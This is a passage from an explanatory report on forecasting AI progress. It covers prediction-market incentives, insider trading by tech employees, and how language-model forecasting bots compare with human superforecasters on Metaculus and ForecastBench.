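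A steady 25% on a ten-year AI contract therefore isn't good evidence that well-informed people believe 25%. Such prices can still be of some use, because people who enjoy betting or want to make a point may trade anyway. The cost of tying up money is small on contracts that last a few months. Four months at 4% a year costs about one cent per dollar staked, less than the typical gap between buying and selling prices on the Anthropic valuation contract.

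#### Interest, subsidies and play money

The most direct remedy is to pay interest on the stake. 方 reports that Kalshi pays users about 3.25% to 4% a year on both cash and open positions. If Kalshi paid 3.25% while savings elsewhere earned 4%, the range of prices at which the trader does nothing would shrink from 7–39 cents to about 9–16 cents. If the two rates matched, the range would disappear. Traders would still need to trust that the exchange will exist in ten years and keep paying. Interest also doesn't help with questions that few people want to trade.

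Subsidies address that second problem. On Manifold, the person who opens a question contributes to the pool of play money that traders bet against, and other users can add more. A larger pool works like a larger b, because it makes prices harder to move and lets accurate traders win more. The Good Judgment Project's results suggest that subsidies help, since prices from its automated market maker were more accurate than those from its auction. But that experiment had at least 70 traders on a typical question, and a subsidy can reward expertise only if people with expertise trade.

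Manifold traders don't give up bank interest when they bet, because the site's currency, mana, is play money. But a long-term bet still ties up mana they could use for other bets. A trader who can double some mana in a month by betting on model releases has little reason to commit it to a question about 2036. To address this, Manifold has at times lent traders back part of their stake. If a site lends back 2% of the remaining stake every day, after five weeks a trader has about half of the original stake free for other bets while keeping the original position.

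Loans make long-range questions more attractive, but they also let people bet more than they can afford to lose, and someone has to cover the loss if a borrower can't repay. A play-money site can write off the debt more easily than a real-money exchange can, which may be one reason Manifold has had more room to experiment.

None of these measures guarantees an accurate price. For example, only seven people set Manifold's price on whether Metaculus's general AI question is too weak. There is also no direct evidence on how much play money raises or lowers accuracy on AI questions. Asterisk wanted to compare Manifold and Metaculus with the real-money exchanges, but found too few questions in common.

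### Traders who already know the answer

Employees of AI companies often know release dates and test results before anyone else, and some appear to have traded on this information. OpenAI fired an employee who had used confidential information on prediction markets, according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. OpenAI has not named the employee or described the trades.

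The same report describes an analysis of Polymarket bets on OpenAI by Unusual Whales, a financial data company. Polymarket records its trades on a public blockchain, where people appear as anonymous accounts called wallets. Unusual Whales had flagged 77 suspicious positions in 60 wallets since March 2023. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, bets on the correct outcome from 13 new wallets totaled $309,486. In November 2023, two days after OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, someone used a new wallet to bet that he would return. The bet made more than $16,000, and the wallet was never used to trade again.

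These bets do not prove insider trading, because the analysis looked for new accounts making large bets, and some people who bet that way are just confident. The wallet that bet on Altman's return is weak evidence on its own, since his dismissal was world news and many outsiders expected him back. Thirteen new wallets betting on the same side within two days are harder to explain by chance, though one person could have opened all of them.

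In the best-documented case, prosecutors in New York charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer, with fraud and money laundering in May 2026. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, alleges in *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* that he looked at confidential company data, then used an account called "AlphaRaccoon" to risk about $2.75 million on Google-related Polymarket contracts between October and December 2025, making about $1.2 million. In September, his lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026).

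The CFTC filed a civil complaint on the same day as the criminal charges. Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026) describes the case as the first of its kind against an employee of a public company. The law firm advises companies to check whether their rules on confidential information cover prediction markets. Drew's *When Will We Reach AGI* reports that many companies are now rushing to stop employees from betting on inside information.

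#### Better prices at other traders' expense

Insider trading may benefit people who read the prices but don't trade. If an employee knows that a model will come out on Thursday and buys Yes shares on Tuesday, the price rises and the public learns something two days early. Anyone who wants markets to collect private knowledge has little reason to object to that effect.

But the insider's profit comes from people who don't have the information, and they can protect themselves only by offering worse prices. Suppose an event has an even chance of happening, and 10 of every 100 orders for Yes shares come from people who know the outcome. The other 90 are equally likely to be purchases or sales. On average, 55 of the 100 orders will be purchases if the event is going to happen, and 45 if it isn't. Given a purchase, the event therefore has a 55% chance of happening, and given a sale, 45%. To avoid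 losing money on average, a trader who fills these orders must charge at least 55 cents for a Yes share and pay no more than 45.

One order in ten coming from an insider is enough to create a ten-cent gap between the buying and selling prices. According to the relationship that Dana and colleagues estimated, people's stated beliefs are more accurate than market prices with a gap that size until about seven weeks before resolution. Insiders may therefore make a price more accurate in its last few days but less accurate in the preceding months, when a forecast would be more useful.

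Insiders can sometimes change the outcome as well. An employee who has bet that a model will come out by 30 September gains if the company skips a final round of safety tests to meet that date, while one who has bet against it gains from a delay. None of the cases above involves an accusation that an insider changed an outcome to win a bet.

#### Catching insiders

Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, argues that transparent trading helps expose insiders (Stephanie, 2026, *Kalshi CEO says prediction markets can catch insider trading*). A case outside AI gives his argument some support. Kalshi noticed that a user had "near-perfect" success betting about $4,000 on contracts about the YouTube star MrBeast, and found that he was a video editor at MrBeast's company. Kalshi fined him $20,000 and suspended him for two years, and his employer dismissed him (Associated Press, 2026).

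Nobody knows how many insiders go unnoticed. An account with a near-perfect record is easy to spot, but an employee who places only one bet, or passes the information to a friend, leaves little evidence. Even when insider trading is exposed, the traders on the other side have already lost their money.

In the listing for its LiveBench contract, Kalshi bans trading by anyone who works for LiveBench or has important non-public information about the ranking. So an OpenAI engineer who has seen the next model's coding scores can't legitimately trade the contract. The ban protects other traders, but it also excludes some of the people who could forecast the result best. Expert panels can include AI company employees, who must still keep their employers' secrets but can use their general understanding of the field without taking money from someone who knows less.

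### Whether the prices help anyone decide

An article in Asterisk expresses doubt that the AI contracts help people make decisions. Its author can't imagine that a person choosing a model, a company choosing a supplier or a politician choosing a regulation would learn much from them. He particularly criticizes Kalshi's weekly contracts on the best AI, saying that a week is too short to matter and that Arena measures what voters like. He runs a company that sells AI forecasts, so he has a commercial reason to find fault with the alternatives.

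The criticism is still fair for most of the contracts in the table above. A company signing a two-year deal with an AI supplier wants to know how well the models will do its own work, how much they will cost and whether they will be available. It gains little from knowing that Google has a 70% chance of leading a public vote on 31 October. The contract on a coding score of 1560 is more relevant to someone deciding when a safety rule should take effect, but a market with 29 traders and $1,151 is a weak basis for policy.

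Asterisk found that, on both Kalshi and Polymarket, markets lasting at least 90 days were more accurate when they had more trading. It found no clear relationship for shorter markets. The heavily traded monthly AI contracts are among the shorter ones, so their volume is not a reason to trust them. Even for the longer markets, the pattern doesn't prove that more trading improves accuracy, because subjects with plenty of public information may attract both more trading and better forecasts.

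Speed is the strongest argument for the exchanges. When news of the war with Iran worsened in March 2026, Polymarket's price for high American inflation rose above 90% well before economists would have published new forecasts. AI announcements can also move prices quickly, because traders can respond to a new model the same afternoon instead of waiting for a yearly survey. A slightly distorted price may be more useful than a careful survey median from months earlier to someone who needs to know today whether an announcement matters.

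That advantage applies only where traders already have a suitable contract. According to Asterisk, a story usually has to be large before it attracts enough traders, so the exchanges are better at following known risks than at discovering new ones. Kalshi's early contracts on COVID-19 attracted only about $8,000 each on average. In one, traders put a 3% chance on German cases reaching a level that they later exceeded, after the Omicron variant arrived. A thinly traded market could easily underestimate the chance of an unexpected AI capability in the same way.

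Exchanges are also more open than panels. Traders don't need an invitation, and a student who knows more than a professor can profit by trading against them. Automated traders can take part too, and Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that some are already very profitable. But access has legal limits. In June 2026, a federal judge ruled that Polymarket had to comply with Michigan's gambling law, and people in Michigan can't trade on Polymarket. The state has also sued Kalshi over its sports contracts.

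The exchanges choose AI contracts that their customers enjoy trading, but sponsors could change that. For each question, a government department or research funder could pay for a market maker, choose a capability and a date that matter to a real decision, and name a substitute benchmark in case the original disappears. At a b of 8,300, ten such questions would cost at most $57,500, less than the Forecasting Research Institute would pay 350 experts to complete one survey at its usual rate. The sponsor would still need traders to earn interest on their stakes in any question that resolves more than a year or two away, and would need enough informed traders who are allowed to take part.

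## AI systems as forecasters

Some automated traders on the exchanges are forecasting bots, which use a language model to estimate probabilities. Bots can also enter polls or answer a panel's questions. By the second half of 2026, the best bots were about as accurate as skilled people on questions that resolve within a few months. There is much less evidence about their accuracy on long-range questions, including those about AI.

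### How a forecasting bot works

Metaculus runs dozens of simple bots that differ mainly in which language model they use. According to *FutureEval Spring Results*, Metaculus's analysis of its contest in early 2026, each bot searches the internet and gives the model a summary of the news, along with the question's background and resolution criteria. The bot prompts the model to write down how much time is left, what would happen if nothing changed, one way the answer could be No and one way it could be Yes, and then to give a probability. The bot runs the prompt five times and combines the answers, so one odd run has little effect.

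The best bots work in several steps. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026), Cassi AI's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for material on each, and discards what is old or irrelevant. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning and produces the final probability. GreeneiBot2, the winner of Metaculus's spring contest, also takes screenshots of the web pages that will be used to resolve a question.

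These extra steps have become more important. In the second quarter of 2025, a simple Metaculus bot using OpenAI's o3 came second out of 96. In spring 2026, the best simple bot came 18th out of 173. Metaculus also ran eight pairs of bots that differed only in how much reasoning the model did, and the bot that reasoned more did better in all eight.

Bots can read far more than people can. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville 2026), a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen describes how its bot read Ethiopian election results in Amharic and checked Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. He estimates that a bot can do a week of his research in half an hour. But bots can't open some web pages, and they are sometimes overconfident or make mistakes with probability.

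### Bots against professionals at Metaculus

Since 2024, Metaculus has held contests between bots and professional forecasters, whom it chooses for their records on the site. In spring 2026, the bots answered 297 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professionals answered 99 of the same questions, which Metaculus had picked largely at random. The professionals had three days for each question and could read one another's forecasts and comments. The bots answered during the last hour and a half and couldn't see what the professionals had said.

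Metaculus compares the combined forecast of the ten professionals with that of the ten best bots. It selects the bots by their scores on the questions the professionals did not answer. If it selected them on the shared questions, the team would include bots that had just been lucky on those questions.

For a question that resolves Yes, the bot team's head-to-head score is

score = 100 × ln(bot team's probability / professionals' probability)

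A score of zero means a tie. If the question resolves No, the formula uses the probabilities that the two teams gave to No. Bots that forecast 60% when the professionals forecast 70% score −15 if the event happens and +29 if it doesn't.

| Contest | Bot team's average score | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
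| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 |

A score of −20.03 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome 18% less probability than the professionals did, and a score of −1.25 means about 1% less. The improvement between those two contests is about four times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance, although each contest used different questions. The low score in mid-2025 is consistent with *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025), a study of 464 Metaculus questions. The best models in that study appeared to beat the site's crowd but did significantly worse than experts.

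The summer result comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). If the two teams were equally accurate, a gap of at least 0.26 points would appear 93.5% of the time. The approximate range in the table follows from that figure and includes a modest lead for either team. The change since spring is also well within the range expected by chance.

Individual professionals still did better than individual bots. In spring, nine of the ten professionals outscored every bot, and in summer four did. The teams may nevertheless have been so close partly because the professionals had already seen each other's forecasts, so combining them added little. The bots worked separately, so combining their forecasts could add more.

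Top forecasters also now use AI for research, so bots that tie with the professionals may have matched people who had AI's help.

### Why live tests are more reliable

Testing a bot on past events is much quicker than waiting for future ones, but it tends to make the bot look too good. A model may have learned the outcome from its training data, or its search may return an article updated after the event. Suppose a bot would have an average Brier score of 0.12 without such leaks. If it finds the answer to one question in ten and scores zero on those, its average improves to 0.108 with no gain in forecasting ability. Developers can also try many versions of a bot on the same old questions and report the one that happened to fit them best.

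In a live test, nobody knows the answers when the bots make their forecasts. The organisers still have to compare the bots with people answering the same questions at the same time. Metaculus does this, but ForecastBench, the other main live test, does not.

### ForecastBench and its human baseline

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench regularly gives AI systems new sets of 500 questions. Half are "dataset" questions, which a program generates from sources such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half are "market" questions from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. According to Epoch AI, scores run from 0 to 100, where 100 is perfect and 50 is an uninformed guess.

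In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) reported that superforecasters were still more accurate than the best model, GPT-4.5, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 (lower is better). In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters. One of them, Cassi's system, scored behind the superforecasters overall, but if the two were equally accurate, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 41% of the time. On market questions alone, Cassi's system ranked ahead of them.

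The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in July 2024, so the AI systems are answering different questions from those the superforecasters answered. It adjusts the scores for question difficulty to compare the two groups, but warns that the comparison becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* (2026) that ForecastBench's superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. The company has a commercial interest, since it sells superforecasters' work, but experiments in its own project support the point, because superforecasters did best in teams that revised often. ForecastBench therefore shows AI catching up with individuals' first forecasts, an easier standard than the one Metaculus uses.

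#### How much comes from the market price?

ForecastBench gives participants the market's price from ten days before their forecasts are due. The superforecasters had these prices too. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates that a system could score 70.9 on market questions by repeating the price. Of 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no better than that.

The institute has also run its own simple models on the same questions, with and without the market price. Their median score was 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it. These models lacked the tools of the best bots, but they would still have scored higher by copying the price. Cassi's system scored 76.6 and the superforecasters 75.6, so both appear to have improved on the price.

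Dominus also tested 527 entries against the market price on the day the forecasts were due. After a correction for multiple tests, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market and none was demonstrably more accurate. The test was demanding because this price was ten days newer than the one in the prompt.

A good score on these questions shows that a bot can improve on a market price. It is weak evidence of how well the bot would forecast questions that nobody trades, where a cheap forecast would be most useful.

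### When people expected AI to catch up

Before the October 2025 results, the statistician Nate Silver predicted that AI would take 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, and the economist Tyler Cowen said one to two years. Bastani and colleagues extended the ForecastBench trend linearly and projected parity in late 2026.

In the fifth wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the institute published in February 2026, participants forecast when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench. The median forecast was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among members of the public.

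The institute's blog post called the superforecasters the "most bullish" group. Good Judgment objected that the post left out an important part of the full report. Many panellists thought beating the benchmark would mean little, because the human scores were from 2024 and many questions depended on looking up data. They also pointed out that so many AI systems enter that one could beat the benchmark by luck.

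The objection changes what the 2028 date means. A superforecaster who thought the benchmark was too easy could therefore expect AI to beat it early, yet expect people to remain better forecasters for much longer. Like the Metaculus dates for general AI, the panel's dates are forecasts of when AI will pass a particular test.

AI probably reached parity on the benchmark five months after the institute published those forecasts. Parity falls short of beating the score, and the superforecasters still led the overall table in July. But all three groups' medians now look late, and the straight-line projection did better than any of them. ForecastBench's weaknesses are also no longer a strong reason to doubt that AI caught up early, because Metaculus's contests, which use current human forecasts, ended in near ties in both spring and summer.

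Bots have done well in open competition too. In July, Metaculus forecasters gave a 15% chance that a bot would win the site's Summer Cup, which has about fifty questions. On 20 August, a bot was in first place and bots held five of the top ten places, according to de Neufville. A year earlier, he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, but he has since changed his mind.

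It is still unclear whether bots will become much better forecasters than people. Alexander quotes a prediction by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people on geopolitical events such as elections. They think that much of what determines these events is random and that people are already close to the limit of how well they can be predicted. A tie between bots and people would fit this view, but steadily improving bots would also tie with people before overtaking them. Alexander thinks one or two more years of results should show whether bots will pull ahead.

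### Bots in markets, polls and panels

The clearest advantage of bots is their low cost. Alexander asked a system from the company FutureSearch how likely the rate of colds in the United States was to halve by 2040. It took five minutes and $8 to produce an estimate of 7%, citing 212 sources. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%, depending on how she read the question.

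Paying all 339 members of the expert panel for one survey of five or six questions would cost about $57,000 at the usual rate. The same money would buy about 7,000 AI forecasts at $8 each. An organiser could ask about hundreds of benchmarks and safety incidents that no exchange would list, and repeat the questions after every major model release. This would avoid much of the delay of expert panels.

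#### Trading where people don't bother

Cheap AI forecasts could also help thin markets. If a sponsor risks about $277 on a question through the automated market maker described earlier, a bot that corrects the price from 50% to a true probability of 60% would earn an expected profit of $8, which covers the cost of one forecast. The sponsor would have to risk about $5,750 to attract a human expert at the panel's rate. In practice, the subsidy for bots would have to be somewhat larger, because their operators also pay for research on prices that turn out to be right.

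One founder told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. People who lose money have less reason to tell such stories, so this isn't evidence that the typical bot makes a profit. The founder also said that his AI had taken most of the easy money and that similar bots were now competing for the rest.

Adding bots to a prediction market doesn't necessarily add information. Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test in which an AI system forecast American interest-rate decisions about as well as the market did, but no better. The system's written reasoning relied heavily on market prices. If many traders were bots like that, a market could look busy while its price reflected the research of only a few people. Bots also wouldn't solve the problem of long-dated contracts, because a bot's owner forgoes interest on the stake as any other trader does.

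#### Bots that make the same mistakes

Combining forecasts works best when their errors differ. If every bot's errors have the same variance and any two bots' errors have a correlation of ρ, the average of n bots has

variance of the average = variance of one bot × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

Averaging the forecasts of ten bots reduces the typical error to 32% of a single bot's if their errors are independent, but only to 91% if their errors have a correlation of 0.8. At that correlation, averaging 274 bots would reduce it only to 89%.

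Nobody has published the actual correlation for the leading bots, but many of them use the same models. Metaculus surveyed bot makers after the spring contest. Excluding Metaculus's own bots, the ten most successful bots whose makers replied all used GPT-5.2 or a later GPT-5 model, and nine used GPT-5.4. The maker of another successful bot included xAI's Grok because its forecasts differed more from the others. The close agreement between FutureSearch and Preseen about colds is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two people who had researched the question separately.

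Adding weaker bots to a team can make its forecasts less accurate. Wilson reports that in the summer contest, the team of ten scored −0.26 against the professionals, while a team of all 274 scored −12.08. A public poll that gave every bot an equal vote could therefore lose much of its accuracy. Organisers can avoid this by selecting bots by their accuracy on past questions, as Metaculus does, and by limiting how many use the same model.

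They can also publish bots' forecasts separately. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) shows forecasts and reasons from Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch beside those of experts and the Metaculus crowd. Readers can see where people and bots disagree, which a single median would hide. The comparison is only a rough test of accuracy because the forecasts were made on different dates and the experts answered questions about only six of the events.

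### Questions that bots haven't mastered

Parity on ordinary questions doesn't show that bots can answer other kinds equally well. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, November 2026) listed areas that still needed testing, including conditional questions, causal questions and AI progress.

A conditional question asks how likely one event is if another happens. The answer depends on two probabilities:

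P(Y if X) = P(X and Y) / P(X)

Policymakers often need conditional forecasts, such as how likely a serious AI accident is if a government requires safety tests. These forecasts can be scored only if the condition comes true. If each condition has a 10% chance, an organiser needs about 1,000 questions to score 100 forecasts. Bots make it practical to ask that many questions, while markets have to refund every bet whose condition fails.

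About a year before Alexander's post, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts there, who were working on a new test, told him they expected gradual improvement and that bots were probably still behind top superforecasters.

Even a perfect conditional forecast may not show a policymaker what a decision would cause. Alexander's example is whether the economy will be bad if the Democrats win an election. Suppose the economy is equally likely to be good or bad before the election. The Democrats have a 70% chance of winning if it is bad and a 40% chance if it is good. Whoever wins, a bad economy has a 60% chance of being bad the following year, and a good one has a 20% chance of turning bad. The chance of a bad economy the following year is then 45% if the Democrats win and 33% if they lose, although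 the election has no effect on the economy.

The false effect disappears if the forecaster answers separately for a good and a bad starting economy. Ten such yes-or-no factors give 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human panel, but a bot could forecast them all for about $8,200 at $8 each. This method works only if the forecaster includes the factors that matter. Researchers also can't observe what would have happened otherwise in the real world, so the institute is testing causal forecasts in Freeciv, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens.

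#### Long lead times

Nobody yet knows how accurate language-model bots are at forecasting five or ten years ahead. All the questions in Metaculus's spring contest resolved by the end of May 2026. In its discussion of ForecastBench, Good Judgment noted that the questions resolved so far had mostly been short-term and rich in data. Testing current bots on questions from 2016 would not show their long-range accuracy, because the models have been trained on information about what happened since.

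Bots' greatest strength, the ability to read hundreds of sources, may also matter less in long-range forecasts. It clearly helps when one of those sources contains a recent election result. But no source contains the state of AI in 2036, so a bot has to judge whether a trend will continue or slow, just as people do.

#### AI progress

The limited evidence on AI questions is discouraging. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. AI proved the Riemann hypothesis in November, which gives that forecast a Brier score of 0.90. A single miss is weak evidence, but Alexander writes that both people and bots have underestimated AI progress every year. Some experts he spoke to doubt that there is a special problem with forecasting AI.

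Metaculus's bot prompt includes a reminder that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. This advice suits a contest in which 67% of the yes-or-no questions resolved No, but it could easily make forecasts of benchmark scores too low. Metaculus could test this by running the same bot on AI questions with and without the reminder. It could also publish separate scores for AI questions, because its spring analysis breaks results down by format, not subject.

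An error about AI could also affect forecasts on other subjects. FutureSearch's system put the chance of halving the rate of colds at 7%, partly on the grounds that this would be extremely difficult "without transformative AI acceleration".
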